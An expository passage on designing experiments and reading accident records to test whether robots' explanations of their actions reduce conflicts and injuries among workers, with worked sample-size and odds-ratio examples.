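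A short experiment may also exaggerate a benefit that soon fades. Suppose that new workers have 8 conflicts with a robot in their first week, 5 in the second and 3 in every later week as they get used to it. With an explanation, they have 4 in each of the first two weeks and then 3 a week. In an experiment lasting only the first week, the explanation would halve conflicts. Over 50 weeks, it would reduce the total only from 157 to 152, or about 3%. The explanation would help more in a workplace where staff or robot policies change often.

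People's trust in an explanation can change over time too. Sakai and Nagai point out that people commonly believe robots don't lie, and that experience with a robot can change this belief. A study participant who meets a robot once may accept an explanation that someone who has worked with it for several months would ignore.

A protective stop can hide a difference because it prevents nearly all contacts in both groups. Researchers can count stops instead, if the settings are the same for everyone. But people who know the robot will stop may walk closer to it than they otherwise would, so the result may not apply to robots without a stop.

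If researchers removed the robot's safety stop, they would have to let the robot hit about 47 people in the group that gets no explanation to detect whether explanations halve the number of contacts. No ethics board would allow this with a robot that could cause serious injury. Researchers can use a soft, slow robot or a simulation instead, but people may be less careful when they know they are safe.

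Researchers can check a simulation by running the same task with a physical robot. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) makes this comparison for a task in which a person and a robot pick up and place parts. People saw identical pictures of the task in both settings, and a "traffic light" controlled how fast they worked. Agreement between the settings would support using the simulator to study how people divide up the work, but it would not show that people step out of the way equally fast when the robot can hurt them.

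### What can accident records establish?

Accident records contain the real injuries that experiments can't include, but they rarely show what the worker expected the robot to do. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) searched a national database of fatal workplace injuries by keyword and identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, or about two and a half a year. A keyword search can miss some deaths and include others in which the robot played little part. NIOSH and its state partners investigated four robot-related deaths in detail, too few to estimate how often misunderstanding is a cause.

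An accident report may list "human error" as the cause even when nobody misunderstood the robot. Suppose a worker is clearing a jam from a robot arm and the arm hits them as it comes free. The worker may have thought the power was off, or known the arm would move but expected to be out of the way in time. An explanation of the arm's policy might not have helped in either case, but locking off the power would have prevented the accident in both.

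Investigators would need to ask injured workers what they had expected the robot to do and compare the answers with the robot's log. They can't interview a worker who has died, and survivors may misremember what they expected because they now know what the robot did. Interviews after near misses would provide more cases, and investigators could hold them within minutes.

Even good interviews would need a comparison group. Suppose that 30 of 100 injured workers had misread the robot. If workers also misread it in 30% of uneventful passes, the records would give no sign that misreading causes injuries. To find out, researchers could stop workers after randomly chosen passes and ask what they had expected the robot to do. If only 10% had misread it, the odds ratio would be

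(30/70) / (10/90) = 3.9

The odds of misreading would be almost four times as high among injured workers as among the others. If misreading really caused this difference, correcting every case would prevent about

30% × (3.9 − 1) / 3.9 = 22%

of injuries. An explanation that corrected half of the cases would prevent about 11%. (These numbers are invented.) Such a calculation would show how much explanations could achieve at best, but not that any particular explanation works. Other causes could also produce the difference, since tired workers may both misread the robot more often and react more slowly.

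An 11% reduction would also be much harder to detect than a halving. If contacts happened in 1% of trials without an explanation, an experiment would need about 120,000 trials per group to detect the smaller reduction.

### Three groups, one policy

A fair test would randomly assign people to three groups and keep the robot's policy and protective stop the same for all of them. One group would get a true explanation, such as "I am turning left because the right side is blocked". Another would get an uninformative message of the same length at the same moment, such as "I am now carrying out the next step of my program". The third would get no message.

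The difference between the true and empty messages shows the effect of the information. The difference between the empty message and no message shows the effect of receiving any message, which might make people pause or trust the robot more. The table gives three possible results, as the share of encounters that end in a conflict.

| No message | Empty message | True explanation | Likely reason |
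|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 4% | The information helps |
| 8% | 4% | 4% | Any message helps, perhaps because people pause |
| 8% | 12% | 8% | Any message makes people less careful, and the information only makes up for this |

Researchers need all three groups to tell these results apart. Without the empty-message group, they would attribute the benefit in the second row to the information. Without the no-message group, they would conclude from the third row that explanations reduce conflicts from 12% to 8%, although people would do just as well with no message.

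To detect a drop from 8% to 4%, the experiment would need about 670 independent encounters per group, allowing for the two comparisons. If each person had ten encounters and ρ were 0.05, that would take about 290 people in total, six times the average sample in Haney and Liang's review. The encounters should include the rare moves that could hurt someone, and people should be free to choose their route.

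The method of counting conflicts can also bias the results. In the experiment with the turning head, an observer counted them, and an observer who can see which signal the robot gives may judge doubtful cases in favour of the signal they expect to work. Motion tracking with a fixed rule avoids this. For example, Shrestha and colleagues counted a hesitation whenever a person's speed changed by more than 0.4 m/s after they had started walking.

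A company could then repeat the comparison in its warehouses or factories, long enough for the novelty to wear off. The arms would need to log every pass, stop and contact, because workers may not report a light touch. With 500 arms in each group and 0.08 contacts per arm each year, the company could detect a halving of contacts in about 17 months. All the arms would keep their usual safeguards, so workers in the group with no message would face no more risk than before. The company should leave out the empty message if the laboratory experiment showed that it made people less careful.
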